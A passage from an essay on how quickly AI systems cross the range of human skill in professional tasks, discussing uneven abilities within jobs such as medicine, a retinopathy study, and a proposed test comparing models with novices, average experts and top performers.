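Suppose a doctor's job has four parts, and AI takes one year to cross the human range in each. If it starts on reading scans in 2015, diagnosis in 2023, persuading patients to take their pills in 2029 and physical examination in 2039, it will take 25 years to cross the range for the whole job. This applies Alexander's point about uneven abilities to a profession. Exams can hide this unevenness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading models outscore experts with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but that researchers still disagree about how far and how soon AI will advance in specialised fields.

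The objection is correct about jobs, but some of the most important decisions in these professions are close to being single tasks, such as a judge's decision whether to release a defendant or a bank's decision whether to lend. An employer can also divide a job so that a machine does the part it is good at. In the retinopathy study that compared eye doctors with an algorithm, general eye doctors who used the algorithm's advice matched its accuracy but didn't exceed it, while retina specialists who used the advice began to exceed it.

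### What would settle it

A fair test would start with about 30 tasks from different professions. For each task, researchers would give the same cases to novices, average experts and the best people they could find, and measure the range of skill before testing any AI. They could then run those cases on every version of a model that its developer still offers, and count the months between the first version that beats the novices and the first that beats the experts.

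The argument implies that AI will cross the narrowest ranges fastest. It would be wrong, or at least not very useful, if narrow ranges took as long as wide ones, as the retinopathy programs suggest they can. Researchers should record results for average experts and the best people separately, because AI might pass the average political scientist within months of passing a student and then need years to match a superforecaster.

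How models perform after the crossing would test the claim about ceilings. If successive models stall near the level of the best humans on one task but keep improving on similar tasks, that task probably has a low ceiling. If they go well past every human using the same information, the experts had failed to learn something. A long tie would be harder to interpret where the answers come from human opinion, since the models may be limited by the judgments they learned from. Tracking the outcomes of a few thousand patients would be slow and expensive, but it would show whether the model or the expert panel was right when they disagreed.
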